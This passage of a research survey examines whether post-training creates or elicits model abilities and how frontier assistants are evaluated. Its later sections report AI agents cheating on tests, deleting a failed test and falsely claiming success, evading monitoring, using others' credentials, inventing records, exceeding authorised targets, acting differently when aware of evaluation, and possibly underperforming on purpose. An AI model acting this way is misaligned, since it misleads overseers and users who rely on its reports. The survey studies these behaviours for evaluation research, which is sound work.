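where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Each answer starts from its probability under the base model, and training multiplies that by a factor that depends only on the reward.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β is 0.2. Training then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e⁵, or about 148. If the base model is right 1% of the time, its odds rise from 1:99 to 148:99, a success rate of about 60%. If it is right once in a billion attempts, the same training raises that to about once in 6.7 million, which makes no practical difference.

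In theory, a weaker penalty allows a much larger increase. With β at 0.05 the factor is 485 million, enough to raise an answer's probability from one in a billion to 33%. Developers could get the same factor with four rounds at 0.2 if they measured the penalty in each new round from the model the previous round produced. But the training program learns only from answers the model samples, and a million samples would have a 0.1% chance of including that one. The limit on sampling can therefore matter more than the penalty.

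The formula also treats each question separately, but a network uses the same weights for all of them, so rewards on easy questions can change its answers to hard questions on which it never earned a reward. The formula therefore leaves out a plausible way for reinforcement learning to go beyond the base model's reach.

### Is the difference one of degree?

Suppose training raises a success rate from one in 10,000 to one in ten. A tester who draws 100 samples from each model has a 1% chance of seeing the base model succeed and will almost certainly see the trained model succeed, so the tester reports a new capability. Another tester draws 100,000 samples, sees about ten successes from the base model, and reports that training elicited an existing capability. Both conclusions are reasonable for the number of samples drawn. Li and Liu accept that the boundary between the two depends on the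 sampling method, the scoring method and the amount of computation, and they don't offer a single way to measure it.

In terms of frequency, then, the difference is one of degree, and a claim that training created a capability needs a stated budget, just as a claim about capability does. The source of the information is a separate question. If a model has never seen a particular ten-digit telephone number, each guess it submits to a program that marks answers right or wrong has a one in ten billion chance of being correct, while a single demonstration contains the whole number.

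The same training method can draw on different sources of information. Fine-tuning on demonstrations can use the model's own answers, filtered by a checker, so that the only outside help is the checker's verdict. Reinforcement learning can include a search engine, which returns text the model has never seen. Li and Liu therefore object to experiments that compare reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on ordinary demonstrations. If reinforcement learning uses a checker to pick out rare successes, the same checker should pick out the examples for fine-tuning.

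### Learning to combine known skills

Much of the evidence that post-training can create a capability concerns skills that a model has separately but can't combine. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used synthetic string puzzles to reduce the risk that the answers were already in the pre-training data. Here, a skill is working out what a function does to a string. For example, if f reverses a string and g repeats its last letter, then f("abc") is "cba" and g(f("abc")) is "cbaa".

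The models learned the single functions first. Reinforcement learning then enabled them to solve combinations they hadn't seen, including combinations of more than two functions, though training included at most two. This ability also carried over to a different task, as long as the model already knew that task's single skills. Next-token training on the same data had none of these effects.

The choice of practice problems was crucial. In a post about the work, Yuan and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning on single functions made the models very good at those functions but didn't teach the models to combine them.

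That helps explain some less encouraging results. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on mathematical skills one at a time. The models often scored above 69% on each skill, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that needed two skills together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves the single skills, but that training only on single skills may not be enough for the combined tasks.

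Code can be an exception. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models learned to write programs that simulate moving objects. On unseen combinations, such as a box that both rotates and moves, full success rose from near zero to 60–70%. The paper's explanation is that a program can merge two simulation modules unchanged, while a combined mathematics problem may need a new step of reasoning. On tests that required a qualitatively different solution, success stayed near zero, as it mostly did in *OMEGA*.

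Some of these gains could come from learning to write longer answers. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, separated the effect of length from that of skill composition using Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. They represented each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning alone, models solved puzzles with more numbers than in training and used tree shapes that hadn't appeared there. They learned balanced expressions like (a + b) × (c + d) before lopsided ones, and stayed weak on those nested to the right, like a + (b × (c + d)). Length can't explain this difference, since these expressions have the same number of operations.

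*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a result in tension with Yuan and colleagues' findings. Its problems are chains of calculations, each using the result of the one before. Reinforcement learning greatly improved performance on chains of three to five when the fine-tuning data included chains of two, but it brought no improvement when the data had no chains, even though the model could do each calculation on its own.

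### Why knowing the parts may not be enough

Reinforcement learning can reward a success only after the model has produced one. GRPO scores each answer relative to the others sampled for the same question, so if all of them fail, none scores higher than the rest. Yuan and colleagues' models presumably got some combinations right early in training, while the unsuccessful models in *Select and Improve* may have got none right.

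Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested this idea by separately measuring how well a model carries out each step of a solution when given that step alone, and how often it produces a complete solution unaided within a feasible number of samples. If a model does well on both, reinforcement learning should amplify what it can already do. If it knows the steps but never completes a solution, its problem is combining them. If it also lacks some of the steps, it needs to acquire them first.

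The experiment used two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 58214 gives 82145 and then 12145. Each test problem required two to four operations, including at least one F and one G, and a program checked every intermediate result. Qu prepared three small models differently, then gave them the same reinforcement learning. The table shows how often each model succeeded on a single attempt before and after that training.

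| Preparation | Qwen3 1.7B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6% | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

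After learning F and G separately, all three models carried out single operations almost perfectly but solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts at each. The two Qwen models had no successes to build on, so they learned nothing from reinforcement learning until they were given a hundred combined examples.

Gemma could already solve a few training problems before reinforcement learning began, so its rise from zero to nearly half on the test is not a clear counterexample. Qu examined the training logs and found that it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. If it solved each of those six once, its success rate was about one in 21,000. A model with that rate would have about a 64% chance of failing all 9,600 attempts on the test, so a score of zero was likely even for a model that could occasionally succeed. Those few successes in training were apparently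 enough to start the learning.

Whether Gemma gained a capability again depends on the sampling budget. With 64 samples per test problem, it solved no problems before training and half of them afterwards, so it gained a capability by that standard. With 100,000 samples, it would probably have had a few successes before training. The Qwen3 model with 100 combined examples showed a similar but smaller change, as its pass@64 rose from 18.0% to 48.2% after training.

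The models that had learned F and then 300 combined examples scored almost zero on G alone, yet they used it correctly in some complete solutions. Qu concedes that the results don't yet show that testing steps separately predicts anything that counting complete solutions doesn't. Training on G separately did seem useful, though. With the same 300 combined examples, Qwen3 began reinforcement learning at 75.1% if it had learned G beforehand and at 0.3% if it hadn't.

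The models have fewer than two billion parameters, and the task is a toy one whose steps are known exactly. A real mathematics problem can have several valid solutions and no agreed list of steps. For these problems, Qu proposes giving the model the first few steps of a correct solution and measuring how often it finishes. If those steps raise its success rate a lot, the model can probably carry out the later steps but doesn't reach them on its own. Qu hasn't yet tested this on natural problems.

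### Reinforcement learning straight from the base model

The findings on repeated sampling suggested that reinforcement learning makes correct answers more frequent without expanding the range of problems a model can solve. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) asked whether this depends on the training that comes before reinforcement learning. They pre-trained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved copies along the way. They then trained each copy in three separate ways, using reinforcement learning alone, fine-tuning on worked solutions alone, and the usual sequence of fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

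After only 4 billion tokens, direct reinforcement learning raised the single-attempt score on GSM8K's school mathematics problems from about 2% to about 18%, and it also raised pass@32. In the usual sequence, where fine-tuning comes first, fine-tuning raised pass@32 and reinforcement learning then slightly lowered it. Bansal and colleagues conclude that direct reinforcement learning expands what the model can do, and that the narrowing other researchers reported arises when fine-tuning comes first. They suspect that fine-tuning had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, so reinforcement learning could only refine them.

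The comparison with the starting model supports a weaker claim than "expansion." From 10 billion tokens onwards, direct reinforcement learning and the usual sequence reached about the same pass@32. Both ended well above the base model and differed mainly in which stage produced the gain. Thirty-two samples are also too few to rule out the base model catching up with more, since some base models needed hundreds in the earlier tests.

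Some runs that started between 4 and 10 billion tokens failed to improve, and the early results exclude them. The base model had eight examples in its prompt while the trained models had none, so its score is reasonably fair, but the two prompt formats differ. Direct reinforcement learning compared less favorably with fine-tuning on the harder MATH problems.

On MATH, adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to pre-training substantially increased the gain from reinforcement learning. A model with four times as many parameters started higher but gained no more. Across the saved copies, the base model's pass@k also predicted the score after reinforcement learning. Both results fit the view that reinforcement learning builds on successes the model can already produce, even when it greatly extends them.

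Training for much longer may extend a model's capabilities further, as in the study of prolonged reinforcement learning that Cheng and colleagues cite. Finding strategies that extensive sampling from the base model missed is the right kind of evidence that training created a capability, though drawing more samples might still reveal those strategies in the base model.

Yuan and colleagues cite AlphaZero as a precedent for learning strategies by reinforcement alone, since it started from scratch and learned to play Go better than human experts. But AlphaZero trained by playing against itself, so every decided game had a winner to learn from, however badly both sides played. A language model may fail every attempt at a contest problem and have no success to learn from.

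### Agents that can search

Tool use gives a model more ways to go beyond its own knowledge, but also more steps where it can go wrong. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a measure for tool use, PASS@(k,T), which is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows at most T rounds of tool use. When T is zero, this is ordinary pass@k.

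The researchers gave Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, which was already post-trained, a tool that searches ten paragraphs per question. Comparison questions need two facts that the model can look up in either order. Bridge questions, such as "What nationality is the director of this film?", need a first search to find out what to search for next. The researchers trained one copy of the model on 200 expert demonstrations and another with reinforcement learning on the same 200 questions. The table shows how many of 100 questions of each kind each model solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five searches per attempt where search was available.

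| Questions | Starting model | After demonstrations | After reinforcement learning | Gained by reinforcement learning | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Comparison | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Bridge | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On bridge questions, the trained model scored slightly lower than the starting model with one attempt (33.5% against 36.3%) but higher as the number of attempts grew. This is the opposite of the pattern Yue and colleagues found. Zhai and colleagues interpreted the result as proof that reinforcement learning taught the agent to solve problems that the starting model could not solve "at any sampling budget".

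The numbers are too small for that. The two models differed on six bridge questions. If chance alone had decided each of them, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur 22% of the time. The model trained on demonstrations solved five more mathematics questions than the starting model, although its training included no mathematics, so differences of this size can arise unexpectedly. An earlier copy from the same reinforcement learning run, saved 150 steps before the end, solved 78 bridge questions, only one more than the starting model. Results from 64 attempts also can't show what would happen with 1,000.

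Searching in sequence may also matter less than the design suggests. With a single search per attempt, the starting model still solved 67 of the bridge questions at least once. Neither it nor the trained model gained much from searching more than twice.

The contrast between reinforcement learning and training on demonstrations is stronger. The reinforcement-learned model solved nine bridge questions that the demonstration-trained model missed, while the reverse happened on only one. A split this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. But the expert demonstrations all followed a fixed template built from the dataset's notes on the evidence. In 64 attempts at a question, the model trained on them tried about 15 different sequences of searches on average, compared with 40 for the starting model and 46 after reinforcement learning. The result is evidence against training on narrow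 demonstrations, but it doesn't show how a more varied set would have done.

### Mechanisms already present before training

Researchers can also examine how a trained model reaches its answers. Zhai and colleagues measured how predictable the trained agent's successful attempts were to the starting model. Perplexity was low, at 2.07 on the agent's search text and 3.08 on its reasoning, so most of this text was likely under the starting model. They conclude that training shifted probability among strategies the model already had. In the five newly solved bridge questions, the starting model had usually found the right first paragraph but failed to use it for the next search, while the trained model copied out the name it needed.

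Zhai and colleagues describe one experiment both as expanding a capability and as reweighting. Under Li and Liu's definitions, the result would count as elicitation if the starting model could produce the same solutions with a larger budget, and as creation if it couldn't with any feasible budget. Even after examining the mechanism, we still have to choose a budget to decide which it is.

An experiment that swapped search results between the two models does little to show whether the improvement came from searching or reasoning. The researchers gave each model the search results from a successful attempt, either its own or the other model's, and asked for a final answer. The four combinations produced 10 or 11 correct answers out of 77 and 12 out of 81, which is too close to tell.

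Studies of model internals also suggest that some behaviours rely on what the model learned before post-training. The refusal direction that Kissane and colleagues took from chat models also worked in base models, and fine-tuning on artificial tasks mostly put a thin wrapper around abilities the models already had. For reasoning, Qu cites several behavioural studies. One varied the pre-training data and found that reinforcement learning concentrated on patterns the models had already learned from it. Another found that models that already checked their work, backtracked and set subgoals improved more under reinforcement learning, and that further pre-training on text rich in these habits helped models that lacked them.

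These are good reasons to expect that post-training reuses existing mechanisms, but they don't show whether the base model could have used those mechanisms without post-training. Qu's Qwen models had learned both F and G, so examining their networks might well have revealed a mechanism for each, yet 9,600 attempts produced no correct combination. Finding the parts of a skill in a base model shows that post-training didn't have to supply them, but we still need to sample from the model to find out whether it can do the whole task.

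### What a stronger model's solutions add

The clearest way to bring new information into a model is *distillation*, which here means fine-tuning it on solutions written by a stronger one. Reinforcement learning has to wait for the model to produce a good answer. In distillation the answer is already in the data, and training raises the probability of each of its tokens, including those the model would almost never have chosen. The training objective is

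L(θ) = − average of log p_θ(y | x)

over the questions x and their demonstrated answers y. An unlikely token costs the model a great deal under this objective, so training pushes hardest where the model and its teacher disagree most. This is also why the argument about staying near the base model doesn't limit distillation in the same way. Nothing in the objective requires the model to have found the answer by itself.

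The experiments on reasoning fit this account. A model trained on DeepSeek R1's solutions still outperformed its base model when both were sampled repeatedly. A similar model also outperformed its base model under repeated sampling, after both had been trained on the task.

Variety also seems to matter. Bansal and colleagues' training set had an average of about 23 worked solutions per problem. Fine-tuning on one solution per problem gave a lower single-attempt score than direct reinforcement learning and about the same pass@32. Fine-tuning on all the solutions beat direct reinforcement learning on both pass@8 and pass@32, which suggests that solutions from people or other models showed the model approaches it didn't find by exploring. Adding reinforcement learning afterwards gave the best single-attempt score, but fine-tuning alone scored higher on pass@8 and pass@32.

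Most of a distilled model's gain can still come from what the base model had already learned. The 920 R1 solutions that Hu and colleagues used can't contain much of the mathematics that AIME covers, so some of Qwen's large improvement on that test probably came from learning to reason at length with that earlier knowledge. Distillation can also transfer very little. The models trained on ChatGPT's replies learned its style but were no better than their base models at factual questions. To show that an ability came from the teacher, researchers would need to distill material that the base model couldn't have learned earlier, such as invented facts or a new method, and then check that the distilled model can use it on questions the teacher never answered.

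## How are ability and default behaviour measured in frontier assistants?

Most of the experiments so far compared a tuned model with its own base model. Developers seldom give outsiders the base models of the strongest current assistants, so outsiders usually have to test the finished assistant. When it fails a task, it may lack the ability, but it may also have refused, stopped early or run out of tokens.

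Testers measure the most an assistant can do by removing whatever might hold it back, for instance by raising the token limit or switching off refusals. To measure what it does in ordinary use, they run a separate test with the limits and refusals left in place and count every result.

### What post-training added to GPT-4 as an agent

In March 2024, METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems carry out tasks on their own, published a study that included the GPT-4 base model. METR built *agents*, which are language models run inside a program (the *scaffold*) that lets them take repeated actions, such as running a command and reading the result. The study's 195 tasks included repairing servers, building a small web service and answering difficult science questions with web access.

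| Agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 base, simple scaffold, demonstrations in the prompt | 5 ± 2% |
| GPT-4 as released in June 2023, simple scaffold | 30 ± 6% |
| The same release with METR's best scaffold | 38 ± 6% |

METR puts the gain from OpenAI's post-training at 26 points before rounding, about the same as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. METR's own work added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. It included better tools, new prompts, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, that picked the best of eight possible actions at each step.

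The 26-point gap is good evidence that a prompted base model makes a poor agent. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4's base model lacked the underlying skills, because METR spent only a day or two on the prompt and thinks better results are likely. An agent also has to write every action in a format the scaffold can read, so a base model that often gets the format wrong will fail long tasks even if it knows how to do each step. The choice of tasks may have widened the gap too, because METR included some groups of tasks only after an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo, a later tuned model, had succeeded on a few of them.

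METR's own work produced only a small gain, which it took as tentative evidence that outsiders can't easily add much to a model that its developer has already tuned well for such tasks. But METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's interface, and it left several obvious techniques untried. Two publicly available scaffolds did noticeably worse with GPT-4 than METR's simplest one, so a tester could easily have understated the model's ability by using either.

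### How many tokens does the agent get?

METR allowed its agents 500,000 tokens per task, and their performance had stopped improving by that point. More tokens rarely helped agents of that period, because they lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in 2026 that this had begun to change in November 2025, and that recent models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger on hacking tasks.

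AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) treats an agent's ability as a curve that shows its score at each token budget. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the score is only a lower bound on the agent's ability. Raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved performance on two software engineering tests by about 25%. In AISI's own set of short hacking tasks, around 8% were solved only when agents had budgets of ten million tokens or more.

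A fixed budget cuts off long tasks first. AISI took 289 software and hacking tasks and compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed for each with the time t that a skilled person would take. The relationship roughly follows

tokens needed ≈ a · tᵇ, with b between 0.7 and 1.0

where a is a constant. A task that takes a person twice as long therefore needs between 1.6 and 2 times as many tokens. AISI also offers round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These rise much faster than the formula allows, since a 40-hour week is only 2,400 minutes, so they are best read loosely. One simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, defeated every model AISI tested until the budget reached at least 30 million tokens.

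The token budget also affects the *time horizon*, a popular summary of ability. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a chosen success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In May 2026, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's test. This estimate is easy to interpret because it includes the budget, the success rate and the kind of task.

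The best models' 80% horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 when their budget rose from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. If tokens had been their only limit, the formula suggests that this 20-fold increase would have lengthened the horizon at least 20-fold. It rose about sevenfold, so the models probably faced other limits too. This check is rough because the formula describes the fewest tokens any agent needs to succeed, while the horizon describes what one model does reliably.

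Newer models gained more from a larger token budget than older ones did. For models released over the previous year, the estimated rate of progress was about 60% higher with the larger budget. The measured effect of post-training is probably also greater when the budget is larger. Training that teaches a model to keep working and fix its mistakes will show little benefit if the test ends before the model makes a mistake.

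More tokens don't help on every test. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. Once scores level off, a failure is better evidence that the model can't do the task. AISI is therefore trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model has stopped solving harder tasks as the budget grows.

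### Two ARC-AGI-3 scores on one day

The software that connects a model to a test, called the *harness*, can change the model's score even when the model has plenty of tokens. The harness passes the model each new piece of information and controls what the model can remember. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI tests, published two scores on the same day for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. This test is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out.

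According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000 with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra scored 99.9% for $19,000. The adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse what it has already worked out.

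More reasoning at each step doesn't explain why Astra scored higher in the adapter than in the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points higher than its score in the Standard harness at maximum effort. On the games it solved in both harnesses at the same effort setting, Astra used 49% fewer tokens in the adapter, probably because it didn't have to work out the same rules repeatedly.

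OpenAI had met the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level. When OpenAI kept Sol's earlier reasoning and condensed the conversation, Sol solved all six levels. OpenAI had an interest in finding a more favourable set-up, but ARC Prize's later result for Astra supports the explanation.

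Astra can score 99.9% with this kind of memory. Its score of 62.7% is the one to compare with other models' results on the Standard harness. Many news reports, including TNW's, instead compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness, an apparent gain of 92 points. With both models on the Standard harness, the gain was 55 points, which is still very large. About two fifths of the reported gain came from changing the harness, much as a change of chat template can inflate the apparent effect of post-training.

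### When the model cheats

An agent can also get a high score without doing the task. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had run in the same scaffold. METR had access to Sol's unedited reasoning. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post about the results because METR had received sensitive information.

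METR reports the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The usual way to estimate it is to fit a curve such as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ˢ)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and s sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. AISI's 80% horizon is the task length at which the same kind of curve passes 80%, so it is shorter than h for the same model, and the two aren't directly comparable.

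Normally, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, METR counts an attempt as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole. R&D World reports what happened to Sol's estimate under this rule and two others:

| How to count attempts that involve cheating | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
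| As successes | More than 270 hours |

METR doesn't consider any of these measurements robust, because the suite has too few long tasks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, so an estimate of 270 hours extrapolates far beyond the tasks METR ran. Excluding the cheating removes data on several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

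Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring how often a user would get the work done as requested. It is a weaker measure of ability, because a model that takes a forbidden shortcut may also have been able to do the task properly. Counting cheating as success may overstate ability, because it credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving it out follows Harding and Sharadin's advice to discard outputs that aren't attempts at the task, but, as they foresaw, the few remaining attempts provide little evidence. The best remedy would be to close the loopholes and run the tasks again, though that takes work on each task and the model may find other loopholes.

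Some models cheat far more than others. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* summarises tests by the company Gray Swan, in which the cheating rate over 25 scenarios ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The counting rule would barely affect the result for a model that rarely cheats, but it could determine the result for one that cheats often.

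### Base models or versions that don't refuse?

Refusals are a particular problem in tests of dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping to make a biological weapon. An assistant that refuses to answer may still be able to, and someone who stole its weights could train the refusals away.

Some people argue that evaluators should also test the base model, because later training can hide an ability without removing it. If developers reward a chess program for close games and punish it for winning, it will learn to lose but may still be able to win. A tester who sees only the finished program would underestimate it, whereas the version from before this training has not learned to lose.

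However, a base model may be much worse at the task for other reasons. Developers want their assistants to be good at software and long tasks, so post-training usually raises performance in these areas instead of hiding ability. METR's agent built on the GPT-4 base model completed only 5% of its tasks. Similarly, in the chess example, testing the earlier version would miss any improvement the program made while it learned to lose. Base models also refuse some harmful requests, so testing them doesn't fully avoid the problem of refusals hiding ability.

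Instead of a base model, evaluators can test a *helpful-only* model, which is post-trained to follow instructions and do tasks well but has not learned to refuse. They can also briefly fine-tune a finished assistant to remove its refusals. Both versions keep the skills that post-training added, so they are usually better for estimating the most a model could do if misused. A base model is still worth trying when a task suits plain text better than conversation, as chess notation did for GPT-3.5.

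Outside testers depend on the developer to give them a helpful-only model, which is dangerous if it leaks. It is also a different network from the one the public uses, so testing it doesn't measure how often the released assistant would help with a harmful request. For its 2026 test of Sol, METR received both the final model and a version OpenAI called "railfree", presumably one without the usual guardrails.

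Developers use several terms for such versions, and they don't all mean the same thing. Production safeguards can include separate programs that block dangerous requests or replies. Switching these off doesn't remove any refusals the model itself has learned. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra, it compared the model with a version of Sol "without production safeguards". On tasks that were difficult or impossible, this version of Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra never did. The comparison shows an improvement in the model only if Astra also ran without those safeguards.

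### Sampling ordinary use

A test of default behaviour should use the system prompt that the product ships with, because a single added line can change the result. *The prompt is the tell, not the reasoning trace* reports that when a system prompt said safety researchers were about to review the response, Claude Opus 4.7 became about 34 percentage points less likely to refuse harmful requests, while a large Qwen3 model became 22 points more likely to refuse. A tester who used this prompt would have underestimated how often Claude usually refuses and overestimated how often the Qwen3 model does.

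The tasks should also resemble the work people give the assistant. In its system card for GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model, OpenAI included tests of harmful requests in conversation. It added that these didn't reflect the model's real risks, since the company had no plans to offer the model as a general chat assistant. After problems with a model that worked on its own for long periods, OpenAI recommended tests that match the tasks and length of real sessions.

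A single sample is unlikely to show a rare behaviour. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce. The agent seriously overstated its success in about 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 sessions, a tester would need about 30,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

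Developers can't collect real sessions until people are using the model. OpenAI partly solves this by taking old conversations, removing identifying details and having a new model continue them. For tasks that involve tools, another language model simulates the tools' responses, using a snapshot of the code and a record of the original session.

*Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compared the rates of bad behaviour predicted by simulated deployment with the rates OpenAI later saw in use. Among kinds of behaviour whose frequency had changed by at least 1.5 times, the simulation predicted the new rate better than the previous model's rate did in 8 of 11 cases, and better than a set of deliberately difficult prompts in all 4 cases where the comparison was possible. The numbers are small, but the advantage over difficult prompts makes sense. Evaluators choose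 those prompts expecting failures, so the failure rate on them is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use.

Deliberately searching for bad behaviour can show that a model is capable of it, but measuring how often it happens requires a sample of ordinary use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes agents that keep changing a task and its surroundings until the tested model misbehaves. These agents have found models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost data.

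### Six models in a test and in real use

A model's behaviour in a test can differ from its behaviour in real use, even when the tasks look similar. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, tested whether six models at OpenAI, acting as agents on long tasks, responded properly to things such as warnings and restrictions, then compared the results with similar situations from real use. All six models did worse in the test, although people usually worry that a model will behave better when it recognises one.

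The news site Infobae reports that success rates were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the test than in real cases, which came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It also reports that references to being tested appeared in the written reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones, depending on the model.

The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to have mattered more than whether they recognised that it was a test. When their reasoning correctly identified the purpose as respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it identified the purpose as resisting *prompt injection*, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, they succeeded 22.8% of the time. An agent that mistakes a genuine warning for such an attack will probably ignore it and fail the test.

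These percentages alone don't show that the guess caused the failure, because a confusing task might cause both. Hsu and Arnesen therefore varied what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Naming the correct purpose raised the success rate substantially, and naming a wrong one lowered it. This is good evidence that beliefs about the purpose affect test scores, but it doesn't establish how much of the gap those beliefs explain, because the real cases were only approximate matches and may have contained clearer warnings.

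Models that did better in the test also tended to do better in use, so OpenAI still considers the test useful for comparing models. That conclusion is tentative because it rests on only six models. The test clearly gave a poor estimate of how often each model respects warnings in practice.

The direction of the gap also doesn't hold for every model. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task with a tempting shortcut and added a line describing it as part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. Cheating fell from 34% to 7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. The comparison used one artificial task and one added line because such runs are expensive, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The added line also hinted at what the test measured, so the result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's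 finding that a bare mention of evaluation makes little difference.

Training can also produce the opposite response. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a version of Claude on flawed tasks that rewarded cheating. The model still refused to help an ordinary user plan a terrorist attack, but Anthropic could get it to behave badly by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader visible. A test that announced the grading would have made this model look much worse than it was in ordinary conversation.

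Recent system cards report how often models notice tests, but readers can't tell from this which way to correct a score. For the Claude Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a specific choice. It found strong signs in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behaviour audit, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in behaviour. The card for GPT-6.2 Astra also reports more signs of awareness than the previous model showed, according to thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

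A model could also underperform on purpose on an ability test. Anthropic raises this possibility in its 2026 risk report, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

The objection about direction and size is fair, because Hsu and Arnesen's experiment shows that developers can measure both. They can run the same task with different descriptions of its purpose and compare the results with real use. Outsiders can vary the descriptions for any assistant whose prompt they control, but to compare the results with real use they need records of real sessions, most of which belong to the developer.

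## How should a fair comparison be designed and reported?

Testers should begin with the claim they want to make, because each of the usual claims about a tuned model needs a different comparison.

| Claim about the tuned model | What to compare | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| It is more useful as shipped | The tuned model in its ordinary setting, and whatever the user would otherwise use | Realistic tasks; refusals, cut-off replies and unreadable answers count as failures |
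| It is more reliable | Both models with good prompts, over repeated attempts at each item | Success rates for each item; equal budgets; a second answer extractor |
| It can do something the base model can't | Each model at its best within a stated budget | The controls for reliability, plus the exact base model, prompts chosen on separate data, equal effort, many samples, practice for both models and a control model |

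### Four scores instead of two

Suppose a tester gives a base model 500 problems as bare questions, and it solves 30% of them. With a well-chosen prompt, it solves 55%. The tuned model solves 62% in its ordinary chat setting and 64% after the tester puts the same effort into its prompt.

| | Ordinary setting | After elicitation | Added by elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 55% | 25 points |
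| Tuned model | 62% | 64% | 2 points |
| Tuned model's lead | 32 points | 9 points | |

The headline gain is 32 points, but the two best scores differ by only 9. The other 23 points are the difference between the 25 points that elicitation added to the base model's score and the 2 it added to the tuned model's.

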